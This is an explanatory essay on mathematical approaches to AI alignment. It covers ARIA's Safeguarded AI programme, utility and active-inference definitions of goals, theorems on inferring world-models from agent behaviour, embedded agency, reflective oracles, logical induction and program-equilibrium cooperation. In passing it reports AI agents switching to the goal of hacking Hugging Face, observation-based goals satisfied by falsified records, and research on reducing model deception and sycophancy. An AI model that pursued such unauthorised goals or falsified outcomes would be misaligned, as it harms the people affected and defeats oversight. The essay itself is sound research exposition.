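One participant in the discussion offered a test using sequences of symbols generated by short random programs. An ideal predictor would consider every program that fits the sequence so far and give more weight to the shorter ones. The participant had predicted that language models would do reasonably well on such sequences without extra training, and reported that they apparently do. The participant said the link to the theory is loose, but the example shows that ideas of this kind can be used to make predictions about existing models.

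The historical cases discussed earlier are mostly famous successes, so the critic's point about selection applies to them too. They also include some warnings. Nordström's theory of gravitation was consistent and elegant, and only observation could show that it was wrong. Einstein gave up flat space partly because of a calculation about Mercury. For computation, the support came instead from agreement between definitions. Turing and Church arrived at very different ones in 1936, and Turing proved that they pick out the same functions. If independent attempts to define agency agreed in this way, that would be good evidence that agency resembles computation, and researchers could look for such agreement without running experiments.

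### ARIA's programme

The largest public test of the mathematical approach comes from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research. Dalrymple (2023) set out the agency's case in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. Dalrymple argued that testing cannot certify powerful AI systems because they will find situations outside human experience. One example was a game of Go in which a strong amateur beat a program considered stronger than AlphaGo, the system that had defeated a former world champion. The program did not detect that its opponent was about to capture a ring-shaped group of its stones.

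A proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Suppose a heating controller halves a room's deviation from the target temperature every minute, while the weather can add up to 1 degree in either direction. If the deviation is at most 2 degrees now, a minute later it is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 degrees, and the same reasoning applies to every later minute, for any sequence of weather within that limit. If someone opens a window and the weather can add 3 degrees, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the room, where the deviation can reach 4 degrees within a minute.

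Dalrymple therefore wanted researchers to start building auditable models that would eventually capture "the physical phenomena and social affordances that underpin human flourishing". The £59 million programme that followed, Safeguarded AI, was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the proofs.

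In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary abilities. ARIA then cancelled a second round of applications to physical systems. The programme had relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes that hypothesis as falsified. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

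Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. It moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and focuses first on cybersecurity, partly because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. In August, ARIA placed the programme in a research area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. In September, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed many of the theory projects as active. It listed others as closed without giving reasons, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on a learning-theoretic approach to AI safety. The programme was still taking applications in early December, according to ARIA's *Opportunity seeds*, and should end in late 2027.

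ARIA changed course for reasons other than a failure of the mathematics, so the programme's history does not refute the original case. It does show that proofs are easiest to use when a property can be stated exactly and engineers broadly agree that it is desirable. "This program never reads outside its own memory" meets both conditions, but nobody has a comparable statement about human flourishing.

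Ammann wants a common language for models that now use separate formalisms, such as differential equations and random processes, and is betting on category theory to provide it. She compares this to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis for the database language SQL. She also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

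### When proofs become cheap

AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, 72 years after Yang and Mills proposed the theory.

If alignment lacks a theorem, AI may supply it in weeks. AI can also help researchers discard a bad definition sooner. Someone who proposes a definition of an agent could ask an AI system what follows from it, and learn within days that it applies to every thermostat or that nothing satisfies it. This might greatly shorten the years of work that Altair says come before a first theorem. But a proof system needs a statement to prove. Nobody has as much experience with a definition of agency as physicists had with Yang–Mills theory, which they had used for decades. Even for that theory, OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak, and experts had to devise stronger tests.

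Levine reports that the model Claude Fable produced about 200 pages of open problems in one night in July 2026. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked whether the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety, and those that passed became the starting point for a public collection. While checking one of them, Sol found a gap in a published proof by Andrew Critch about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. It proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. This shows that models can find errors in the field's existing mathematics, but not that they can tell which problems are worth solving.

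Other evidence suggests that AI agents do best when people have already specified the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But people had chosen the measurements, so the result doesn't show whether a low deception score means a model is honest.

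## Defining goals and beliefs with existing mathematics

Economists, statisticians and neuroscientists defined goals and beliefs mathematically long before anyone built a capable AI agent. Their definitions make it possible to prove that a sufficiently adaptable agent's behaviour reveals what it has learned about the world. These proofs assume we already know the agent's goal and the boundary between the agent and the world.

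### An agent that sees part of the world

Suppose a doctor, who could be a person or a program, has to choose between two treatments for a disease that affects two kinds of patients. Treatment A cures 90% of the first kind and none of the second. Treatment B cures 60% of the second kind and none of the first. The doctor can't see which kind a patient is, but has a test that identifies the kind correctly 80% of the time.

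This is a small example of a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent with incomplete information. At each step the world is in some state (the patient's kind). The agent receives an observation (the test result) and chooses an action (the treatment), after which the state may change. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far.

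The agent's world-model gives the probability of each observation in each state and the probability of each next state after each action. This model may not match the world. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that leaves a pizza in motorway traffic because its map labels the motorway as the customer's address.

A belief is a probability distribution over states. At each step the agent predicts the new state from its world-model, then corrects the prediction with Bayes's rule. The rule multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the products to add up to one. If 30% of patients are of the first kind and the test points to that kind, the two products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The doctor's belief that the patient is of the first kind rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63.

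### Goals as utilities

In economics, a goal is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified this in the 1940s from four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: an agent that prefers L to M and M to N also prefers L to N.
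3. Continuity: small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse a preference.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω),

where the sums run over all outcomes ω. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. For example, let full recovery have utility 1 and no recovery 0. A patient who is indifferent between a certain partial recovery and a 70% chance of a full one then gives partial recovery a utility of 0.7.

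A doctor who values every cure equally will choose whichever treatment is more likely to work. Without the test, B is the better choice and cures 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of patients. With the test, the doctor can give A to patients who test as the first kind and B to the rest, which cures 55%. The test is valuable to this doctor only because it changes some decisions.

It is less clear why an AI system should satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is that other agents can exploit an agent that doesn't. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each exchange, and after three exchanges it has what it started with and less money. Levine suggests that competition may therefore favour agents that behave like utility maximisers, and notes that developers often train agents with a numerical reward. But the trained agent won't necessarily adopt that reward as its utility, as shown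 by the agent that learned to go right instead of going to the coin.

### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats both belief and action as ways of reducing surprise. It begins with a practical difficulty. Bayes's rule requires a sum over every possible state, and a world with 40 yes-or-no features already has more than a trillion. Active inference therefore allows only beliefs from some simpler family and chooses the member q that minimises the free energy

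F = D(q, exact belief) − log P(x).

Here P(x) is the probability the agent assigned to the observation x before it arrived, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of extra code length also used in Watanabe's generalization error. Since P(x) does not depend on q, minimising F brings q as close to the exact belief as the family allows. An agent can minimise F without computing the sum over all states.

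The goal in active inference is also a probability distribution, g, over the observations that the agent would like to receive. The agent looks for a policy with a low value of

Σ E[−log g(x)] − Σ I(z; x),

where both sums run over time. The first is the expected surprise of future observations, measured against the goal. The second is the information that each observation x should provide about the hidden state z. In Levine's example, a creature whose g is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

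The first sum is expected utility in another notation. If u = Σ log g(x), minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility on observations becomes a goal distribution if g is proportional to eᵘ. If a cure has utility 1 and no cure has utility 0, g assigns the two outcomes probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

The translation covers only goals about observations. A utility function can also depend on states that the agent never sees, such as whether a patient stays well after leaving hospital. This restriction is serious for alignment because a falsified record of a cure satisfies a goal about observations just as well as a real cure does.

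Active inference adds the second sum, which gives information a value of its own. The doctor's test provides about 0.24 bits of information on the patient's kind. If A were the only treatment available, a utility maximiser would give up no utility for the test, but an active predictor would still give up some. Levine describes this term as a less demanding substitute for the long-range planning that would show which information will be useful. The term also makes the unit of utility matter, because doubling every utility halves the relative weight that an active predictor gives to information, while a maximiser's choices stay the same.

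A well-known objection to active inference is that an agent that avoids surprise should sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. The standard reply is that g describes what the agent wants, not what it expects, and that a dark room provides no information. This reply works only because somebody has chosen g, so active inference does not explain where goals come from any better than utility theory does.

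### The thermostat and the air conditioner

One can test from the outside whether a system has a world-model by changing the world and seeing whether the system adjusts. Causal models describe such changes exactly. A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each effect given its causes. An intervention replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. Seeing smoke makes fire more likely, but switching on a smoke machine does not. A causal influence diagram adds nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility.

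Levine imagines connecting a thermostat's output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the air conditioner stays on. The thermostat controls the temperature only as long as nobody changes the machinery around it. An agent that kept succeeding after such changes would have to keep track of what each machine does.

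Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried to prove something like this in 1970, in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem proves much less than its title states. It establishes only that some optimal regulator responds to each state in a fixed way, and a device that does the same thing in every state meets that condition. Conant and Ashby did not ask how the regulator would respond if someone changed the system. The theory of interventions, which Judea Pearl and others developed mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, provides a way to ask that question, so this attempt did fail at a point that later mathematics addresses.

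### Reading a world-model from behaviour

In Richens and Everitt's theorem, an experimenter can intervene on any combination of variables in the environment and hide some of the agent's observations, telling the agent each time what has changed. If the agent always responds with the best possible policy, then for almost all causal influence diagrams, its choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by at most δ, its choices determine an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to δ for small δ. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any such change.

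To apply the method to the two treatments, suppose the experimenter sets the share α of patients of the first kind, tells the doctor what it is, and takes away the test. Treatment A then cures a share 0.9α of patients and B a share 0.6(1 − α). These are equal at α = 0.4, so an optimal doctor gives B below that point and A above it. Someone who knows only that the doctor wants cures and where the switch happens can infer that B's cure rate is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of A's. They can't infer the rates themselves, which could be 90% for A and 60% for B, or 45% and 30%.

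To find the rates, Richens and Everitt compare the case of interest with one whose result they already know. The patient is of the first kind with probability q. Otherwise, the experimenter ensures that B works and A fails. The chance of a cure is now 0.9q with A and 1 − q with B, so the doctor switches treatments at q = 1/1.9, or about 0.53. If A's rate were 45%, the switch would come at about 0.69. Each switch point therefore gives an equation in which the rate is the only unknown. Repeating the procedure also reveals the arrows. If setting one variable to different values changes the inferred probabilities of another, the first influences the second.

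"Almost all" means the exceptions have measure zero among possible probabilities and utilities. They occur, for example, when two effects cancel exactly, or when a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but not their average.

Richens and Everitt conclude that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have learned a causal model. This is true in the sense that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct one. But a very long table listing the best response to every intervention would contain the same information, and few people would say the table understands anything. The theorem does not show how an agent stores this information or whether it uses a causal model.

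The full test is also impractical. A two-valued variable can be left alone, reversed, or set to either value, so ten such variables allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, combined interventions, even before mixing them in different proportions. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each revealed only one action.

The 2024 theorem does not apply to the thermostat, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not change the environment that its utility depends on. This assumption excludes most control problems. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove it, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to decisions that do change the environment.

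### New goals in the same world

Another approach is to keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goals. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with finitely many states, whose rules never change and in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

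The policy of a competent agent determines the probability P of every transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and goals with 51 sub-goals, the bound is 0.1 if the agent is perfect and 0.2 if it succeeds a quarter as often as a perfect one. With 201 sub-goals, the weaker agent's bound also falls to 0.1. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment if it sometimes completes long enough sequences of sub-goals.

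The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot's attempts to open a door succeed 70% of the time. The experimenter gives it the goal of opening the door either more than k times in 50 attempts or at most k times, and its first action commits it to one of the two. An ideal robot chooses "more than k" when k is 34 or less and "at most k" when k is 35 or more, so the experimenter can infer from the switch that the success rate is about 35/50. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can extract the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if the agent is optimal.

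They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The average error in the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals that the agent could handle well on average. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state.

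The theorem requires an agent to be competent but does not require it to satisfy the rationality axioms. Richens and colleagues note that current AI agents do not satisfy them. Older theorems, such as one by Leonard Savage, use such axioms to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent. But we may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that acts at random and has learned nothing.

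A predictive model can contain less information than a causal one. Suppose air pressure and a barometer's needle always change in the same step. An agent can predict both without knowing which drives the other, and those predictions are enough to pursue any goal in an undisturbed world. Once somebody starts turning the needle by hand, the agent also needs to know which drives which. Adapting to changed environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

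### Which systems are agents?

These theorems assume that the system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for that. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as effectively as a purpose-built plug does, but the rock would not adapt to a wider pipe.

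Their main example is a mouse that can step left or right on ice. It slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. The mouse changes direction if the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and it has time to learn this, or if the ice starts to make it slip most of the time. But if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice. The mouse's goal is therefore the cheese, and its position is only a means of getting it.

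In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed an earlier test, which counts a system as an agent if naming a goal makes its behaviour much shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress. They also object that the test is based only on what a system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent.

A thermostat connected to an air conditioner does not adapt, so by Kenton and colleagues' definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change after training. But a language model told that two buttons have swapped functions may well press the other one without any retraining, in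 which case it meets the definition by itself.

The test can also detect influence that a diagram of the system doesn't show. Some researchers had proposed scoring a content recommender on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such models from records of how people reacted to past recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, as Kenton and colleagues define it.

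The test guarantees correct results only under strong assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally after every intervention. Another assumption fails when a person and a robot share a utility function, and the method then classifies them as a single agent.

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2025), Kagan, Earp and colleagues object to judging agency by behaviour, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems by how they process information. Class I systems pass their input on unchanged, apart from scaling and noise. Class II systems transform it by a fixed rule and may have a memory. Class III systems also change the rule as a result of their own activity, which Kagan and colleagues consider necessary for agency but not sufficient.

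Their classes are harder to apply than they look. The examples of Class I include on/off thermostats, and those of Class II include "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same device under another name. Language models are also hard to classify. A model's parameters are fixed while it runs, but earlier text changes how it responds to later text. Whether this counts as memory or a change of rule depends on how one describes the system.

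Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, criticise tests like Kenton's for modelling agents from the outside, because predicting a system's behaviour does not explain what causes it. They distinguish pursuing a goal, switching goals, generating goals and fully determining one's own acts, and argue that most outside tests start with pursuing a goal. The criticism matters most for moral responsibility, since an engineer who wants to know what a system will do may not need a theory of free will. Goal-switching is also a practical concern, as when the agents took on the goal of hacking Hugging Face.

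For language models, the most widely used measure avoids these definitions. The evaluation group METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. According to Levine, the time horizon on software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months and faster recently. The 2025 theorem suggests that such an increase should require better world-models, although its n is the number of sub-goals, not hours, and it assumes competence across many goals. The time horizon measures how well a system pursues the goals that testers set, not which goals it would pursue otherwise.

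### Limited computation

An ideal utility maximiser has unlimited computing power. It has to update its beliefs exactly and compare every possible plan. With ten actions available at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ action sequences, even before accounting for what the agent might observe along the way.

Existing mathematics is enough to define a limited agent. One can restrict its beliefs to a simple family, as active inference does, or its policies to those that a computer can carry out within a given time, and then choose the best of what remains. Economists have studied various forms of bounded rationality for decades. They still disagree about which restrictions describe a real agent, but that is a modelling decision, and their theories do not share a single failure that a new tool would fix. Finding the best policy within the restrictions may itself take more computation than the agent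 has, which creates a regress. Suitable mathematics has been available for much of the long delay since von Neumann and Morgenstern, which also suggests that no basic tool is missing, except perhaps for agents that reason about their own computations.

### The line between agent and world

All these definitions require someone to first separate the agent's actions and observations from the states of the world. Kenton and colleagues show how much depends on this choice, using a common training method in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts their reward. Their test identifies two agents with different goals in a detailed diagram of the system but only one in a coarser diagram, though both diagrams are accurate. An intermediate diagram that leaves out the actor's own goal would wrongly suggest that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.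 Their test takes the variables as given, and Ohmura and colleagues treat the boundary between agent and world as a separate problem.

This gap differs from the problem of limited computation on the first check, because none of these theories contains a definition of the boundary that could be restated in older terms. On the second check, the identifiable point of failure is that the standard model does not include the policy in the world's state. The model therefore cannot represent actions that change a program's policy, such as editing its own code or damaging the computer it runs on. The third check does not apply, because there is no accepted tool from which to measure a delay.

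### Goal and world-model together

Richens and Everitt assume they know an agent's utility and infer its world-model. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from behaviour and a known model of the environment. Even then, determining the goal fully requires seeing optimal behaviour in several environments. If both the goal and the world-model are unknown, behaviour alone cannot determine them.

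A simple argument shows why. Suppose a system switches on a heater whenever the room is cold. It may want warmth and believe that the heater warms the room, or it may want cold and believe that the heater cools it. In general, an agent with a world-model P chooses the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(ω | a)u(ω).

Swapping the labels of any two outcomes in both P and u only reorders the terms of the sum. Every action keeps its expected utility, so the agent behaves the same way even though its goal and beliefs have changed.

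Assuming that the agent's beliefs are roughly true can often rule out the stranger combinations. The theorems of 2024 and 2025 in effect do this by assuming that the agent is competent. But the assumption is least reliable when something has gone wrong. The drone that leaves a pizza on the motorway may have a bad map or a bad goal, and its engineers need to know which because the repairs are different. Levine cites a 2018 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for the general result. They also argued that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem when the agent may be irrational.

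This case is unusual under the three checks. The definitions of goal and world-model already exist, and attempts to infer both together fail at a definite point, but no future tool can repair the failure, because the argument covers every method that relies on behaviour alone. Progress requires further assumptions, such as that the agent learns from its mistakes, or other data, such as records of its training or the activity inside its network.

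Some data of the last kind come from a 2022 experiment, described by Richens and Everitt, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside the network. When they altered it, the model predicted moves that fitted the altered board, even when that board was unlike any in its training data. This is better evidence that the network uses a world-model than its moves alone would be. But the researchers had decided in advance to look for a board. Richens and colleagues point out that such methods can leave it unclear whether the world-model is in the agent, in the probe (the tool trained to read the network's activity), or partly in each.

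## New mathematics for agents that are part of their world

Standard decision theory fits someone playing a video game. The player sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and could in principle hold every rule of the game in mind. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare this player with an agent that is part of the world it is trying to change. This agent has no fixed channel between itself and the rest of the world. It is smaller than the world, so it cannot store an exact model of it. It is made of the same kind of material as the world, so it can change itself by acting. The world may also contain copies of the agent, or other agents that predict what it will do.

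Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent, shows the difficulty. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No program can compute AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI.

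Describing an agent inside its world takes little new mathematics. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the environment as a universal computer that runs the agent as one of its computations, an idea that goes back to Turing and Church. Defining what it means for such an agent to choose well is harder. An agent that knows its own program may be able to work out that it will take action A. Action B then has probability zero, so the usual formula for its consequences gives 0/0. Kolmogorov's general definition of conditional expectation does not help, because it leaves the answer arbitrary for events of probability zero.

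### Players who predict each other

Game theorists met part of this problem early, because each player in a game is part of the other's world. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a version in which both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If the second player predicted that the first would choose heads, it would choose tails, but if the first predicted that, it would choose tails too. No pair of choices is consistent with both players predicting each other perfectly.

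John Nash's 1950 solution lets players randomise. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player's best reply is p = 0 when q is below ½ and p = 1 when q is above ½. At q = ½, every p is equally good. The second player's best reply is q = 1 when p is below ½ and q = 0 when p is above ½, with every q equally good at p = ½. The only equilibrium is therefore p = q = ½.

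Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. L. E. J. Brouwer had shown around 1911 that any continuous function from a solid cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, maps at least one point to itself. In one dimension, the function's graph is a continuous curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where output equals input. Brouwer's theorem does not apply directly to best replies, because they can be discontinuous. In Matching Pennies, the matching player's best probability of playing heads, p, jumps from 0 to 1 as the other player's probability of playing heads, q, passes ½.

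Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem covers such jumps. It applies to rules that assign each point a set of points, if each set is convex (contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the graph of the rule includes its own edges. At q = ½ the set of best replies is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which fills the jump. A fixed point is a combination of strategies that are best replies to one another. In 1951 Nash gave another proof that an equilibrium exists, using Brouwer's theorem directly. In this proof, each player shifts some probability towards actions that would have done better, in proportion to the gain. This rule is continuous, and it leaves the strategies unchanged only at an equilibrium.

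One can define an equilibrium without either theorem, and von Neumann had already proved in 1928 that equilibria exist in games between two players with opposed interests. The fixed-point theorems made it possible to prove this for all finite games, but they give no fast way to find an equilibrium. In the 2000s computer scientists showed that finding one, even for two players, is as hard as finding Brouwer's fixed points in general. The calculation is much easier when the two players have opposed interests, and in 2017 programs that approximate equilibria beat leading professionals at two-player poker.

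Nash's theory still requires someone to list the players and their options separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be ordinary programs within the world. Programs that simulate each other run forever, so they added an oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can consult. A program can ask it whether some program M outputs 1 with probability greater than r. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above r and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

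This exception avoids the usual paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above ½, x would have to be 1, making 1 − x equal to 0. If 1 − x were below ½, x would have to be 0, making 1 − x equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be ½.

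In Matching Pennies, the first player can ask the oracle whether the second will choose heads with probability greater than ½, and play heads if the answer is yes. The second can ask the same question about the first, and play tails if the answer is yes. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose this way are at a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their questions obey the rules. Conversely, they used the existence of Nash equilibria, which follows from Brouwer's or Kakutani's theorem, to prove that an oracle exists for suitable finite sets of questions.

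Reflective oracles also helped with the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. Players who learn about each other by Bayes's rule need beliefs that give some probability to the strategies the others actually use. Since the others also choose best replies to their beliefs, the set of strategies the players consider must contain the best replies to beliefs about that set. Only small sets were known to meet this condition until *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used reflective oracles to construct a much larger one, though it described the result as "purely theoretical".

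In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supplied one. Their set of strategies includes every computable one. When the players know the game and repeat it forever, their behaviour comes within any chosen margin of a Nash equilibrium. A computer can approximate these strategies with a series of improving guesses, but nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. In principle, agents can learn about a world that contains others like themselves, but they still need unlimited computing power to work out all the consequences of their beliefs.

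### Prices for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic, so anyone certain of arithmetic must be certain of the digit, even without having calculated it. The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in 1950. Applying the rule only after somebody proves the implication is not enough, because it leaves open which probabilities to assign before then.

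*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Each day a slow theorem prover outputs more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares. A trader is any program that computes its trading strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses, judged by the theorems proved so far, stay within some limit while its possible gains, judged the same way, grow without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

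Traders can improve the prices without knowing much. If a statement and its negation cost 40 cents each, a trader can buy both for 80 cents and is sure to receive $1, whatever the statement means. Another trader might buy shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" whenever they cost less than 9 cents. If a tenth of these digits are 7s and no efficient method predicts them, the trader gains at least a cent per share on average. To limit its risk, it waits until earlier digits are settled before buying more. Its profits would grow forever if the price stayed low, and a similar trader would profit if it stayed high. In a logical inductor, the price must therefore approach 10 cents.

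The difficulty in constructing such a market is that prices depend on trades and trades depend on prices. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's purchases to vary continuously with the prices, then apply Brouwer's theorem to the rule

new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy,

with the result kept between 0 and 1. A negative number means a sale. If a trader would buy 0.6 − p shares at price p, the rule moves any price to 0.6, where the trader buys nothing. In general, at a fixed point the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, so it cannot make a profit. The algorithm combines all the traders into one, with smaller weights for those later on the list, and searches for prices that limit the combined trader's gain on day n to 2^(−n) dollars. Its total gain can then never reach $1.

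Continuous trading strategies also allow stable prices for self-referential sentences, such as "this sentence will cost less than 80 cents today". If everyone bought below 80 cents and sold at or above it, no price would be stable. With continuous strategies, a stable price exists. Over a series of such sentences, it approaches 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on. Logical inductors also come to trust their own later prices, except in paradoxical cases like this one.

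Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". Their algorithm is extremely slow, there is no computable bound on how long it takes to reach good prices, and nobody can direct it to work on a particular conjecture. Logical inductors also don't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion for choices. Roughly, an agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about how to earn rewards, and follow those whose predicted rewards materialise. The paper also characterises the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they play against each other.

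A related experiment used arbitrage to test language models. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked eight models of that year for probabilities on logically related questions, and measured the guaranteed profit a trader could make from the inconsistencies. On some checks, consistency correlated with forecasting accuracy at above 0.9, so it may be useful for comparing forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. Other checks gave little signal. They then built a forecaster that adjusted a model's answers to remove the inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the targeted checks, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

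### Programs that read each other's code

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. That argument is no longer enough if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then one extra space in the other program's code would prevent cooperation.

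*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other will. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955.

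Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and □φ stands for the statement "Peano arithmetic proves φ". By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. The proof constructs a sentence L equivalent to □L → φ, using a method Gödel introduced in 1931.

1. If L has a proof, then arithmetic can verify that proof, so □L has a proof too.
2. From L and □L together, φ follows. Hence □L → □φ.
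3. By assumption □φ → φ, so □L → φ.
4. This last statement is equivalent to L, so L now has a proof.
5. Arithmetic can verify that proof, which gives □L, and step 3 then gives φ.

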